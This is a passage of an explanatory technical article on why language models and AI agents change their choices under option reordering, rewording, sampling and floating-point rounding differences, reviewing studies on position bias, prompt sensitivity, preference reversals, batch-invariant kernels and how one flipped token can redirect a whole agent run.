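In another experiment, Lin and colleagues tested whether a model would still choose the correct answer when it appeared late in a list. With 80 options, they identified the wrong answer that Llama scored highest, then inserted the correct answer at different points in the list. The later they inserted it, the more often Llama kept the wrong answer. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, also tended to choose early options even though it gave more attention to later ones, which is evidence against the explanation that models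 favor early options because they pay less attention to the end of a list.

Option order also affects decision models, a new class of model that takes a question with a fixed set of options and returns a probability for each one instead of writing text. Programmers use them for quick choices inside larger systems, such as which tool an agent should call next. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) tested ten of them in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*. They measured worst-case accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order tried. For OpenAI's Decisions API, worst-case accuracy was 97.8% of average accuracy with 4 options and 44.2% with 151 options.

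That comparison overstates the effect of list length, because the number of orders tested equalled the number of options. The model had to be right in all 4 orders tested for the short list and all 151 for the long one. If a model had an independent 1% chance of error in each order, it would pass the short test 96% of the time and the long one only 22% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so the size of the overstatement is hard to estimate. The researchers also report the share of pairs of orders that give different answers, which does not have this problem.

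### Averaging over both orders, and its fault

The usual remedy is to ask the question in every order and average the answers. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) did this in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between job candidates meant to be equally attractive. For a nursing job, for example, one candidate had three years of experience in clinical decisions and six in patient care, the other had six and three, and the prompt called the two skills equally important. Within individual orders, a candidate's position or letter strongly influenced the choices, but averaging across orders brought most of them close to an even split.

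Valkanova and Yordanov point out that they always listed the two skills in the same order within each candidate's description, which could have favoured candidates who were stronger in one of them. Averaging over the order of the candidates cannot remove this bias.

The study mainly tested the effect of adding a third candidate who was worse than one of the original two in both skills. This addition increased the share of choices going to that original candidate in both models and all six occupations, except for mechanical engineering with GPT-4. Averaging made the increase easier to see by separating it from the much stronger effect of order.

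An even split after averaging over both orders can reflect either indifference or a position habit. Two equally good candidates should produce an even split, but so will a model that always picks the first candidate, even if it slightly prefers one of them.

Milder biases also distort the average. Suppose the gap between two options equals the noise scale, and the bias towards the first option is three times that gap. The model picks the better option 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% of the time when it comes second, which averages to 55%. Without the bias, the same gap would give 73%. The average still favours the better option but makes the preference look much weaker than it is.

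If the model's probabilities are available, it is better to convert them to log-odds and average those instead. Here the log-odds in favour of the better option are 4 in one order and −2 in the other. Their average is 1, which is the true gap in units of noise and corresponds to a 73% chance of choosing the better option. This method is exact only if the bias is the same size in both orders.

Many commercial models do not provide the necessary probabilities. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) reports that OpenAI returns no token probabilities for GPT-6 Luna when the model reasons first, and that Anthropic does not return them at all. JEV, a commercial decision model from TypeSafe, gives a probability for every option but rounds it to two decimal places. A strong position bias can push the rounded value to 1.00, and the log-odds cannot be recovered from that. In such cases, researchers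 can still use Yin and colleagues' method of sampling many answers at a higher temperature, but it requires many more calls.

A steady answer doesn't prove a sound preference either. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, had three models play five games with hidden information, including two small versions of poker, and compared their moves with those of a near-optimal strategy. They looked at 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which that strategy called for different moves in different situations. In 10 of these, the model made the same move in every situation under greedy decoding.

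A test of whether reordering the options changes a player's move also needs some questions on which the right answer changes. Without them, a player that always bets would pass with a flip rate of zero, even though it ignores the game. In a wider set of 46 combinations, raising the temperature to 0.2 reduced the number with a constant move from 16 to 5. Some of the new variation may be random rather than a response to the cards, so it is not by itself a sign of better play.

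### Decision models that ignore order

Averaging requires at least one extra call per choice, and the number of possible orders rises from 2 for two options to 24 for four and over 3.6 million for ten. Liu and colleagues looked for a method that needs less computation. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter decision model and applied eight methods to it or to similarly trained variants. The table gives selected results, averaged over seven datasets of exam questions, customer requests and web tasks.

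| Method | Average accuracy | Points lost in the worst case | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 67.9% | 10.4 | 1× |
| One correction for each position | 67.9% | 12.5 | about 1× |
| Four training passes in shuffled orders | 67.7% | 9.5 | 1× |
| Average over 8 random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 | 8× |
| Shortlist, then average over rotations | 68.5% | 0 | 14–32× |
| Separate encoding of each option | 60.5% | 0 | 1× |
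| Tree attention, used in training | 67.9% | 0 | 1× |
| Tree attention, added after training | 66.8% | 0 | 1× |

Correcting for position means estimating how much a model favours each place in the list and removing that amount from every answer. The correction made matters worse here, partly because some of the datasets were too small for a good estimate. The researchers conclude that most of the order sensitivity was specific to each question rather than a general preference for one position. This fits the colour and résumé results, where the bias changed direction with quality. But Liu and colleagues had spread the correct answers evenly across positions in the training data, which would have discouraged a general preference. Chat models trained without that precaution may have more general bias to correct.

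Shuffling the options during training helped only a little. The extra passes through the same data seem to have caused overfitting, since accuracy on datasets unlike the training data fell from 59.5% to 57.1% after four passes.

Three of the methods remove order effects completely. One scores each option alone to make a shortlist, then averages over rotations of that list. *Consider, Then Choose* formalised this method for decision models. It is accurate but slow. Another method encodes every option separately from the question, which lowered accuracy by 7.4 points. It did especially badly on questions such as "Which of these is not...", where an option means little without the question.

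Attention is the mechanism through which a language model uses earlier tokens when it processes a new one, and a mask determines which tokens it may use. Tree attention uses a mask that lets the tokens of each option draw on the question and on earlier tokens of the same option, but not on any other option. Every option also starts from the same position number. The model therefore processes each option the same way wherever it appears in the list, and compares the options only at a final token that draws on all of them. This takes a single pass. On a benchmark of hard exam questions, the median response time rose from 35.5 to 38.7 milliseconds.

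A version with 4 billion parameters averaged 74.3% accuracy regardless of option order. The slightly larger d3-mini, an open model without this design, averaged 78.9% but fell to 72.7% in the worst case. Users who can fix a good order in advance might still prefer d3-mini, but those who take their lists from other websites cannot count on getting a good order.

The method requires access to the model's internals, so someone using a closed model cannot apply it. Liu and colleagues tested it only on models that answer in one pass. An agent that writes out its reasoning has to discuss the options in some order, which could reintroduce an order effect.

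Order invariance does not widen the gap in value between two options. A shopping agent with tree attention would choose the same headphones whichever pair was listed first, but a slight rewording of the request could still switch its choice if it valued the two pairs almost equally.

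## Wording, format and irrelevant context

Rewording a request can change the score of every possible answer, but much of this change has no effect on the choice. If a new phrasing raises the logits of "Left" and "Right" by 5 each, the odds between them stay the same. As with a position bias, a rewording changes a greedy choice only if it raises the logit of the trailing option, relative to the leading one, by more than the existing gap. A phrasing that raises "Right" by 0.5 relative to "Left" reverses a lead of 0.3 for "Left" but not a lead of 2.

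### How a rewording moves the scores

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked at why two prompts with the same meaning give different scores. A model converts a prompt into a vector of numbers, h, and transforms it layer by layer. For two nearby vectors, approximately,

|change in log-probability| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖Δh‖

Here Δh is the difference between the vectors of the two prompts, and the gradient measures how steeply the answer's log-probability changes with the vector. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones, whereas an image classifier tends to pull inputs of the same class together. Forcing the distance to zero at one layer reduced the sensitivity, which supports this explanation. But the formula gives only an upper bound, so a large bound doesn't mean that the log-probability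 will change much. The experiments also used small models, with at most 4 billion parameters.

*PSF-Med* (2026) traces one such shift to a single internal feature of a model that answers questions about medical images. The feature is active for formal questions, such as "Is there radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly?", and inactive for casual ones, such as "Does this show a big heart?" When it is active, the model leans towards "No". The more the feature's activation changed between two phrasings, the more the logit gap between "Yes" and "No" changed, with a correlation of 0.71.

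Irrelevant text can both add a bias and shrink the gap. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked models yes-or-no questions about pictures, with and without an unrelated passage. If m is the lead of "Yes" over "No" without the passage, the lead with it was roughly

a × m + b

For the small model LLaVA-1.5-7B, on questions about which objects a picture shows, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05. A lead of 3 therefore falls to 0.6 and the answer stays "Yes", but a lead of 1 falls to −0.5 and the answer flips to "No". On this estimate, every "Yes" with a lead below about 1.9 flips, and every "No" stays the same. The researchers suggest that the passage takes up some of the model's attention, which weakens the picture's influence on the answer and adds an influence from the passage itself.

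Flips were most common where the original lead was small. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) reports the same pattern for surface edits to French text. In all six models tested, answers changed from correct to incorrect most often in the quarter of cases with the smallest margins.

Some choices that flip after a rewording would have flipped without it. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge pairs of answers to 500 prompts with and without a description of the task as coding assistance. The outcome differed on 23.3% of prompts, but rerunning the two versions also changed it on about 19%. The description therefore accounted for only about 4 percentage points, mostly on mathematics prompts, which it described incorrectly.

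### Formatting and the scoring dispute

Early measurements suggested that even punctuation in a prompt could substantially change a model's accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the capitalisation, separators, spacing and numbering in the prompts for 53 tasks. The median gap between the most and least accurate formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Larger models, instruction tuning and additional worked examples did not eliminate this sensitivity.

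Most of these results came from comparing the probabilities that a model assigned to the valid answers, without letting it write a full response. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of scoring creates much of the apparent sensitivity. A model may give the right answer in a form that the scoring method misses.

One study tested seven newer models with 12 prompt templates. When Google's Gemma 2 was scored by answer probabilities on a set of science questions, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemma wrote its answers freely and another language model marked them, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. This scoring method also made the rankings of four open models more consistent across templates, raising the average correlation from 0.30 to 0.92.

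This is strong evidence that average accuracy is steadier than the early work suggested, at least for these newer models, but weaker evidence that individual answers are steady. Hua and colleagues also had people mark answers to 50 questions from each of six datasets, under all 12 templates. The share of questions on which the answers were all right or all wrong ranged from 88% on a set of short factual questions to 52% on a set of graduate-level science questions. On the other questions, the template affected whether the model was right, but these gains and losses can cancel in the average. The figures also do not count changes from one wrong answer to another.

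Many agent choices have no answer key. When an agent books one of two suitable hotels, the surrounding program carries out the booking as written, so a different booking is a real change regardless of scoring. Scoring can still be a problem when researchers have to decide whether two tool calls amount to the same action. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared agents' calls with the intended ones. A rule that required every argument to match accepted 600 of 1,011 calls (59%), but two human reviewers who checked a sample estimated that 94% to 96% carried out the intended action. Counting every difference in the arguments as a flip would therefore exaggerate the flip rate.

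### Rewording an agent's instructions

*DelegationBench* tests when an agent should act and when it should check with the user first. Each of its 156 scenarios contains an instruction, some context and a proposed action, such as deleting a file. The model can act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse.

Pochampally put 48 of these scenarios to ten models in five equivalent formats. Between formats, the rate at which a model chose to act changed by at most 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B. Models that answered more consistently when the same prompt was repeated also tended to shift less between formats. The random utility model predicts this, because a wide utility gap between options makes both noise and bias less likely to change the choice.

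The benchmark also includes 16 paraphrased scenarios. GPT-OSS-20B gave the same answer to the paraphrase and the original 82.5% of the time, about the same as its 82% rate when identical scenarios were repeated. Its changes of answer on paraphrases may therefore be mostly noise. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer 96% of the time on identical scenarios and 87.5% of the time on paraphrases, and two of the 16 paraphrases changed its rate of acting by at least 60 percentage points. These comparisons are rough because the rates for identical scenarios come from the whole benchmark rather than only the 16 that were paraphrased.

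A separate set of 24 scenarios tests whether models react to alarming words or to real consequences. One group pairs each of the phrases "permanently delete" and "remove" with both a disposable cache file and a thesis. The table shows how far each factor changed the rate of acting, averaged over the ten models and ignoring direction.

| Type of action | Risky-sounding word | Consequential context |
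|---|---|---|
| Changing code | 6 points | 94 points |
| Changing a calendar | 5 points | 33 points |
| Cleaning up files | 2 points | 28 points |
| Posting on social media | 7 points | 11 points |
| Making a purchase | 10 points | 10 points |
| Sending an email | 1 point | 1 point |

The context mattered at least as much as the word in every group, so the models were not simply reacting to alarming vocabulary. The published interaction effects imply that, on average, the word made a difference in only one of the two contexts in each group. In the purchase group, it changed the rate by 20 points in one context and not at all in the other. This would make sense if the context had already settled the decision in one case and left it close in the other. But each group has only four scenarios, and the word's effect differed in direction between models. The change in wording is also not always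 trivial, since "permanently delete" conveys something that "remove" does not.

*AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) tested ten models, most of them small, on mathematics problems and questions that require several documents. Among edits of similar size, paraphrases and synonyms changed the final answer about 20 percentage points more often than reordered sentences, new layouts or irrelevant sentences did. The agent's first action usually stayed the same, but its reasoning diverged from the second step onwards. A small Qwen model wrote the paraphrases and a slightly larger one checked them, so some may have changed the meaning of the question.

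Agents' behavior may depend even more on wording when instructions are open-ended. In an 80-run pilot, *Read and Ignore* (2026) gave agents no set task and rephrased the prompt that told them they were free to act. In one scenario, the share of runs in which a Qwen model said it needed an instruction was 60% under the original wording, 0% under one rephrasing and 100% under another. Rewording can also affect the results of safety scenarios.

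### Why stable rankings allow unstable choices

Mazeika and colleagues found much more stability when they looked at values across many outcomes. Besides changing the option labels, they estimated the values of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with altered capitalisation, punctuation and spelling, and with different phrasings of the question. They also placed the questions after long, unrelated software logs. For each kind of change, the estimated values correlated strongly across versions, whereas a comparison set of random values did not.

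*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applied the same procedure to seven newer models, and the fitted values correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit.

As with the labels, a strong correlation can hide frequent flips between neighbouring options. Suppose a model ranks 500 outcomes whose values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and each wording adds a random shift to every value, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The values under two wordings have a correlation of 0.99, and only about 4.5% of all pairs change order. But neighbours near the middle of the ranking are typically only 0.005 apart, much less than a typical shift, so about half of those pairs change order.

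An agent often chooses between options of similar value. For example, a search for headphones under $150 with good reviews removes most of the clearly worse products, and the few that remain may be nearly tied. The flip rate among them can be far higher than among pairs drawn at random from the whole shop.

Averages can also hide these flips, because individual decisions can flip in opposite directions without changing the overall score. *EconEvals* (2025) measured how patient six models were in economic decisions, using 36 versions of the prompt. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in scores, and the prompt version had no significant effect. This result doesn't rule out flips in individual decisions, and the test was mild because the versions differed only in the names of the people mentioned.

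Estimates of what a model would pay for a feature seem to be less robust than rankings. Reusens and colleagues found that paraphrasing their hotel questions produced a wide range of estimates, and that some models were more sensitive than others. Each estimate is the weight on the feature divided by the weight on price, so it can change a lot when the weight on price is small.

### The same answer every time, until the wording changes

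A choice can be repeatable and still depend on the wording. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of gene activity data and asked for the top 20 genes among those with borderline statistical evidence. Each model returned the same list in all ten runs.

Riasat then compared the lists that two similar wordings produced, dividing the number of genes on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap was 0.74 for GPT-5.2 and 0.08 for Gemini 3. For lists of 20 genes, that is about 17 shared genes for GPT-5.2 and about 3 for Gemini 3.

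Claude's overlap was 1.00, but this does not show that its ranking was sound. In a related ranking task, it returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table.

The experiment does not show that Gemini's changes were flips between nearly tied genes. One wording emphasised statistical significance and the other the size of the effect, which Riasat acknowledges may have changed the criterion. Two genes can be far apart on both measures and still switch order when the criterion changes. A cleaner test would state one exact sorting rule and vary only the surrounding words.

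### Choosing and pricing

A question can also ask for a price instead of a choice. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) traces the comparison of prices with choices to 1971 work on people by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. Some people choose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize but put a higher price on one with a small chance of a large prize. Researchers call this a preference reversal. To test whether it is systematic, they compare how often it happens with how often people choose the riskier gamble but price the safer one higher.

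Language models show the same asymmetry. In an experiment with Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5, each model chose between the gambles in 28 pairs and, in separate calls, named a selling price for each gamble. The table shows how often the choices and prices disagreed.

| Reasoning setting | Chose safer, priced riskier higher | Chose riskier, priced safer higher | Total |
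|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 38.9% | 9.5% | 48.4% |
| Highest | 25.4% | 5.3% | 30.7% |

Even at the highest reasoning settings, the share of choices favouring the safer gamble differed from the share of prices favouring it by an average of 27 percentage points per pair. If the models had been nearly indifferent both when choosing and when pricing, averaging many answers would have brought these shares into line, and each kind of disagreement would have occurred about 25% of the time. Disagreement was rare on separate test pairs in which one gamble was clearly better.

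Unequal noise could still explain some of the asymmetry. Suppose a model chooses the safer gamble 90% of the time, so the choice is not a near-tie, but prices that gamble higher only 60% of the time because its prices are erratic. The usual reversal then appears in 36% of comparisons and the opposite reversal in 6%, although both methods favour the safer gamble overall.

Other evidence suggests that the valuations themselves depend on how the researcher asks. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that models rating outcomes one at a time gave more weight to gains than to equal losses and responded less to each further increase in the amount. Their ratings were more proportional to the amounts when they rated the outcomes together, and the extra weight on gains largely disappeared when they chose between gambles. These results do not explain why models put high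 prices on risky gambles, since a weaker response to large amounts should lower those prices. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether a model's average numerical judgments could all come from one stable set of dollar values, and found that they could not. Random noise is an unlikely explanation because the test used averages.

A systematic reversal differs from a near-tie flip because the value gap can be wide under both questions, but in opposite directions. Adding a few cents to one prize would break a near-tie, but it would not change either answer when the gap is wide. A purchasing agent that chooses suppliers by comparing them directly, but sets its bids by valuing each one separately, could favour one supplier in its choices and another in its bids every time.

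## Sampling, seeds and rounding errors

An agent can change its choice even when the prompt stays the same. Sometimes this happens because the operator has set the temperature above zero, so the program draws each token at random. In other cases the operator has set the temperature to zero and expects identical output, but rounding errors in the model's arithmetic change which token scores highest. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) stress in *Stochastic CHAOS* that only the random sampling is a design choice, and that turning it off does not remove the variation caused by rounding errors.

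### Deliberate randomness

Temperature changes how often the second-ranked token appears, but not which token is most likely. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that dividing all the logits by the same number keeps them in the same order. If an agent gives two different answers to one prompt at temperature zero, the logits must have changed between runs.

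Fixing the seed makes the program repeat its random draws, but a rounding error can still change a sampled choice. Suppose the program emits "Left" whenever its draw is below the probability of "Left". If the draw is 0.601 and a rounding error raises that probability from 0.600 to 0.602, the answer changes from "Right" to "Left".

### How a rounding error changes a token

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round the result of each addition. Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart.

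Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, use the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 to show that the order of addition can change a rounded sum. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 1 to 0.0016 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

Each layer of a language model adds up thousands of products. A graphics chip (GPU) splits these sums into parts, computes the parts in parallel and then combines them. The split can depend on the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. A request might share a batch with three others at night and thirty at midday, so the order of the additions can differ.

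Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company quoted by Willison (2025) in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, says that language models give different outputs for the same input mainly because the load on the server varies, and the batch size varies with it. Many engineers had blamed unpredictable timing inside the chip, but according to the lab, the usual calculations contain almost no steps whose result depends on which part finishes first.

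If rounding moves each logit by at most ε, the token chosen by greedy decoding can change only if the top two logits are within 2ε of each other. For example, BF16 numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. Suppose "Left" has a logit of 12.5 and "Right" has 12.4375. If a different batch size lowers "Left" by one step and raises "Right" by one step, greedy decoding picks "Right" instead of "Left". If "Right" had started at 11, the same shift would not have changed the token.

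*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured these shifts by running questions 50 times alongside varying sets of other questions, on four open models and four types of chip. The logits moved by similar amounts whether a token was likely or unlikely, but the probabilities moved noticeably only between about 10% and 90%. This follows from the softmax formula. With two candidate tokens, a small shift δ in the logit gap moves a probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, so a shift of 0.1 moves a probability of 50% by 2.5 percentage points but one of 99% by only 0.1 points. The models differed little in the size of their shifts, so Fu and colleagues suggest that differences in stability come mainly from how many near-tied choices a model faces and how long its answers are.

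The effect of batch size is less clear. Fu and colleagues found larger shifts in larger batches, whereas Yuan and colleagues found larger shifts in smaller ones. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found hardly any difference in the typical shift between batches of 2 and 64. They also found that the shift could vanish at particular text lengths. On one small model, in batches of 8 or 16, more than half of the logit margins moved when the text was 384 tokens long but none moved at 512 tokens, so testing only the longer text would have missed the problem.

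### How often tokens flip

In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compared the output of five open-weight models run in a batch with a reference run whose arithmetic did not depend on the batch. They counted a flip when the two runs produced different tokens after identical text, and stopped counting once the texts diverged. On mathematics and programming problems, between 0.3% and 1.3% of decoding steps (one per token) flipped.

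The flips were concentrated at low margins. Llama 3.1 8B had an average of 1.24 rival tokens within 0.5 logits of the leader when the token flipped between runs, compared with 0.12 when both runs emitted the same token. In 94% of its flips, the two runs had swapped the top two candidates. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found an even sharper pattern in a very small Qwen model. All 62 flips in one test occurred in the 4.3% of steps with margins below 0.05.

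A low rate per token still adds up over a long answer. Llama 3.1 8B flipped on 0.48% of steps on the MATH500 problems. If every step were independent, the chance of at least one flip in 200 steps would be

1 − (1 − 0.0048)²⁰⁰ ≈ 62%

The steps are not independent, because some answers contain many close calls and others few. If half the answers had a flip rate of 0.96% per step and the other half never flipped, the average would still be 0.48%, but only about 43% of answers would contain a flip. The same batch shape also produces the same rounding errors each time, so rerunning a request under identical conditions gives it no new chance to flip. The 62% is therefore at best an estimate for one change of conditions.

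The simple sum can still come close to the observed rate. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's main test, the model produced 197 flips across 256 answers, which averaged 119 tokens. If flips were independent, 54% of the answers would contain at least one, and 53.8% of the answers differed. The test covered only one small model and one set of school mathematics problems, so the agreement may not hold elsewhere.

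Yuan and colleagues suggest that longer answers diverge more because rounding errors accumulate as the model writes. Chu and colleagues looked for this accumulation in the stored calculations that a model carries from one token to the next, and found none before the first flip. On their evidence, a longer answer is more likely to diverge because it contains more near-ties between possible next tokens, while the rounding error at each one stays about the same size.

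#### The number format

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, which differed in GPU type, GPU count and batch size. They tested each set-up in BF16, in FP16, which stores three more binary digits of each number than BF16, and in FP32, which stores 16 more. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, more than 90% of answers to MATH500 differed between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Benchmark scores also varied, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points for this model on a small set of competition problems.

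They also give an example of a single flip. In one set-up, the model gave the next word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap between the two words' logits shrank from 0.125 to almost zero, and 0.125 is exactly the spacing between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32.

A more precise number format reduces flips because it makes the shifts smaller. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that typical shifts were eight times as large in BF16 as in FP16, as expected from FP16's three extra binary digits. In 32,640 steps there were 320 flips in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. Flips were thus about seven times as common in BF16 as in FP16, close to the eightfold difference in shifts, as expected if small margins of every size are about equally common.

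### Prefix caches and 4-bit models

An agent sends its whole record back to the model at every step, and most of that text has not changed since the last step. To avoid repeating work, servers store the results of their calculations for the earlier text in a prefix cache. Reusing these results changes how many tokens the server processes at once, which changes the order in which it adds numbers.

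*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect on 80 tasks in which an agent uses tools over several turns. Every request ran alone at temperature zero with a fixed seed, so neither sampling nor other users' requests could affect the output. With the cache off, repeated runs produced identical tokens in all ten combinations of model, software and number format. Switching the cache on changed the agent's output in 37.4% of tasks for the 16-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B and 82.5% for a version with parameters compressed to about 4 bits each. People who run models on their own computers often use such compressed, or quantised, versions.

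The table shows how the flips in the 4-bit version depended on the logit margin.

| Logit margin | Tokens | Flipped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.01–0.03 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 0.03–0.1 | 33 | 14 | 42% |
| 0.1–0.3 | 90 | 22 | 24% |
| 0.3–1 | 246 | 20 | 8% |
| 1–3 | 629 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Above 3 | 8,038 | 0 | 0% |

Compression caused more flips by enlarging the shifts in the margin, not by making close calls more common. The median shift rose from 0.028 to 0.16, while about 0.6% of tokens had a margin below 0.1 in both versions. When the researchers converted the compressed parameters back to a 16-bit format and used ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the share of changed tasks fell to 33.4%, even though the detail lost in compression was still missing. The extra flips therefore came mainly from the way the software calculates with 4-bit numbers. The test used only one program,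 llama.cpp, and other software may behave differently.

The cache also makes a run hard to repeat, because its contents depend on what the server did earlier. By default, llama.cpp keeps a second store of whole conversations, and rerunning the 4-bit agent changed 31 of the 80 tasks. With that store disabled, only one changed. When the researchers restored the cache to a known state, the runs matched exactly. The server was deterministic, but its output depended on a history that a user does not see and cannot include in the request.

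### Near-tied tokens and near-tied options

Most of these figures count changed tokens, many of which do not affect a decision. A model that writes "I know" instead of "I have" may still reach the same conclusion. *Same Request, Different Answer* could not test this on the agent tasks because the models succeeded at too few of them. On 500 school mathematics problems, the cache changed the text of 227 of the 4-bit model's answers but the correctness of only 12. The cached answer was correct in nine of those 12 and the uncached answer in three, a difference that chance could explain. The first count of changes in correctness was about four times too high because the scoring program rejected correct answers in an unexpected format.

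Many different lines of reasoning can reach the one right answer to a mathematics problem. A choice between two equally suitable hotels has no single right answer, so whether an agent's first comparison begins with "cheaper" or "quieter" may settle which one it books. Token flips therefore probably change the outcome more often when options are nearly tied than they did in the mathematics problems, though these experiments did not measure this.

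A strong position bias can also produce a wide logit margin between two products that the agent values about equally. A wide margin is therefore evidence that rounding errors won't change the output, but it doesn't show that the agent has a clear preference. To find out how often rounding errors change an agent's decisions, an operator has to compare the actual bookings or purchases.

### The fixes and what they cost

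The most direct remedy is to add the numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. Batch-invariant kernels do this. (A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU.) *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines' version produced identical output in 1,000 runs of one model, with a throughput loss of about 61.5%, and that the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, reduced the loss to about 34%. *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74% with such kernels, and instead pads batches to fixed shapes so that the faster kernels give repeatable results. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch shape only for requests that need reproducible output.

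The slowdown from enforcing batch invariance has shrunk quickly. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary with the batch because of switching between kernels. By fixing only the settings that cause a switch, they achieved batch invariance at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two widely used serving programs.

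Another approach is to check tokens after they are generated. LLM-42 recomputes every token with deterministic arithmetic and corrects any that differ. Since few tokens flip, Chu and colleagues check only those with a margin below a threshold. The table gives the extra time for three models in batches of eight, along with the overhead of LayerCast, a method from Yuan and colleagues that stores parameters in 16 bits but calculates in FP32.

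| Model | LayerCast | Check every token | Check low margins | Tokens checked by margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +354% | +65% | +29% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +374% | +48% | +24% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | +345% | +72% | +85% | 50% |

Catching the last few flips adds considerable running time. For Llama, checking margins below 0.5 made 97.5% of answers match the reference and added 7% to the running time. Matching all of them required a threshold of 4 and added 29%. The DeepSeek model had so many small margins that selective checking took longer than checking everything. Chu and colleagues chose each threshold on the same problems on which they report a complete match, so selective checking could still miss a rare flip on other tasks.

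Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to eliminate near-ties by fine-tuning a model of half a billion parameters with a penalty whenever the margin between its top two tokens was too small. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the strongest penalty they tested on the mathematics task cut token flips by 35% and reduced accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The mildest penalty cut flips by 10% and reduced accuracy by 1.3 points, a loss that could be due to chance. The remaining flips occurred at the same typical margin as before, and the benefit did not carry over to programming problems.

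This training could also make margins less useful for detecting doubtful choices. The penalty favours whichever token is already ahead, whether or not it is correct. If applied to an agent's choices, it could turn a narrow lead into a wide one without giving the agent any better reason for the choice.

### The case against determinism

Joshi and colleagues argue that identical output is the wrong goal. A language model produces a distribution of possible answers, and a single fixed answer hides the rest. If an agent would choose one hotel 51% of the time and another 49%, greedy decoding on deterministic kernels books the first every time, which looks like a firm preference. The same objection applies to safety tests, because a harmful answer that a model usually refuses to give may appear only in repeated samples.

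They distinguish three goals. Bitwise determinism means exactly the same output each time. Distributional reproducibility means that answers occur with the same frequencies across seeds, hardware and batches. Semantic stability means that the meaning or outcome stays the same even if the words vary. They would prioritize the last two, and they point out that some reasoning methods, such as sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer, depend on variety.

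Much of this criticism is about relying on one greedy answer, which deterministic arithmetic does not require. An operator can sample at a temperature of 1 with recorded seeds on batch-invariant kernels. Each run is then repeatable, and running many seeds shows the distribution of answers. Deterministic arithmetic is also useful in training. Xin and colleagues report that a reinforcement learning run in BF16 stayed stable under their system but collapsed under the standard settings.

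Rounding errors are also a poor substitute for sampling. An agent that favours one of two answers by 60% to 40% has a logit margin of about 0.4, which is larger than most of the shifts in these experiments. At temperature zero, it will nearly always give the favoured answer, whatever the batch. Rounding errors reveal a close choice only when the two answers are almost equally likely, and even then the split between them depends on the server's traffic rather than the model's probabilities.

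## How one flipped choice changes an agent's whole run

An agent's choice affects its later ones, so two runs that differ in an early choice continue from different information. When a model answers a single question, a flip changes only that answer.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the open model Qwen3-32B at temperature zero. The task was to add a method to Paginator, the part of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file whose location it had assumed, inserted its code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, examined the surrounding code more carefully and succeeded.

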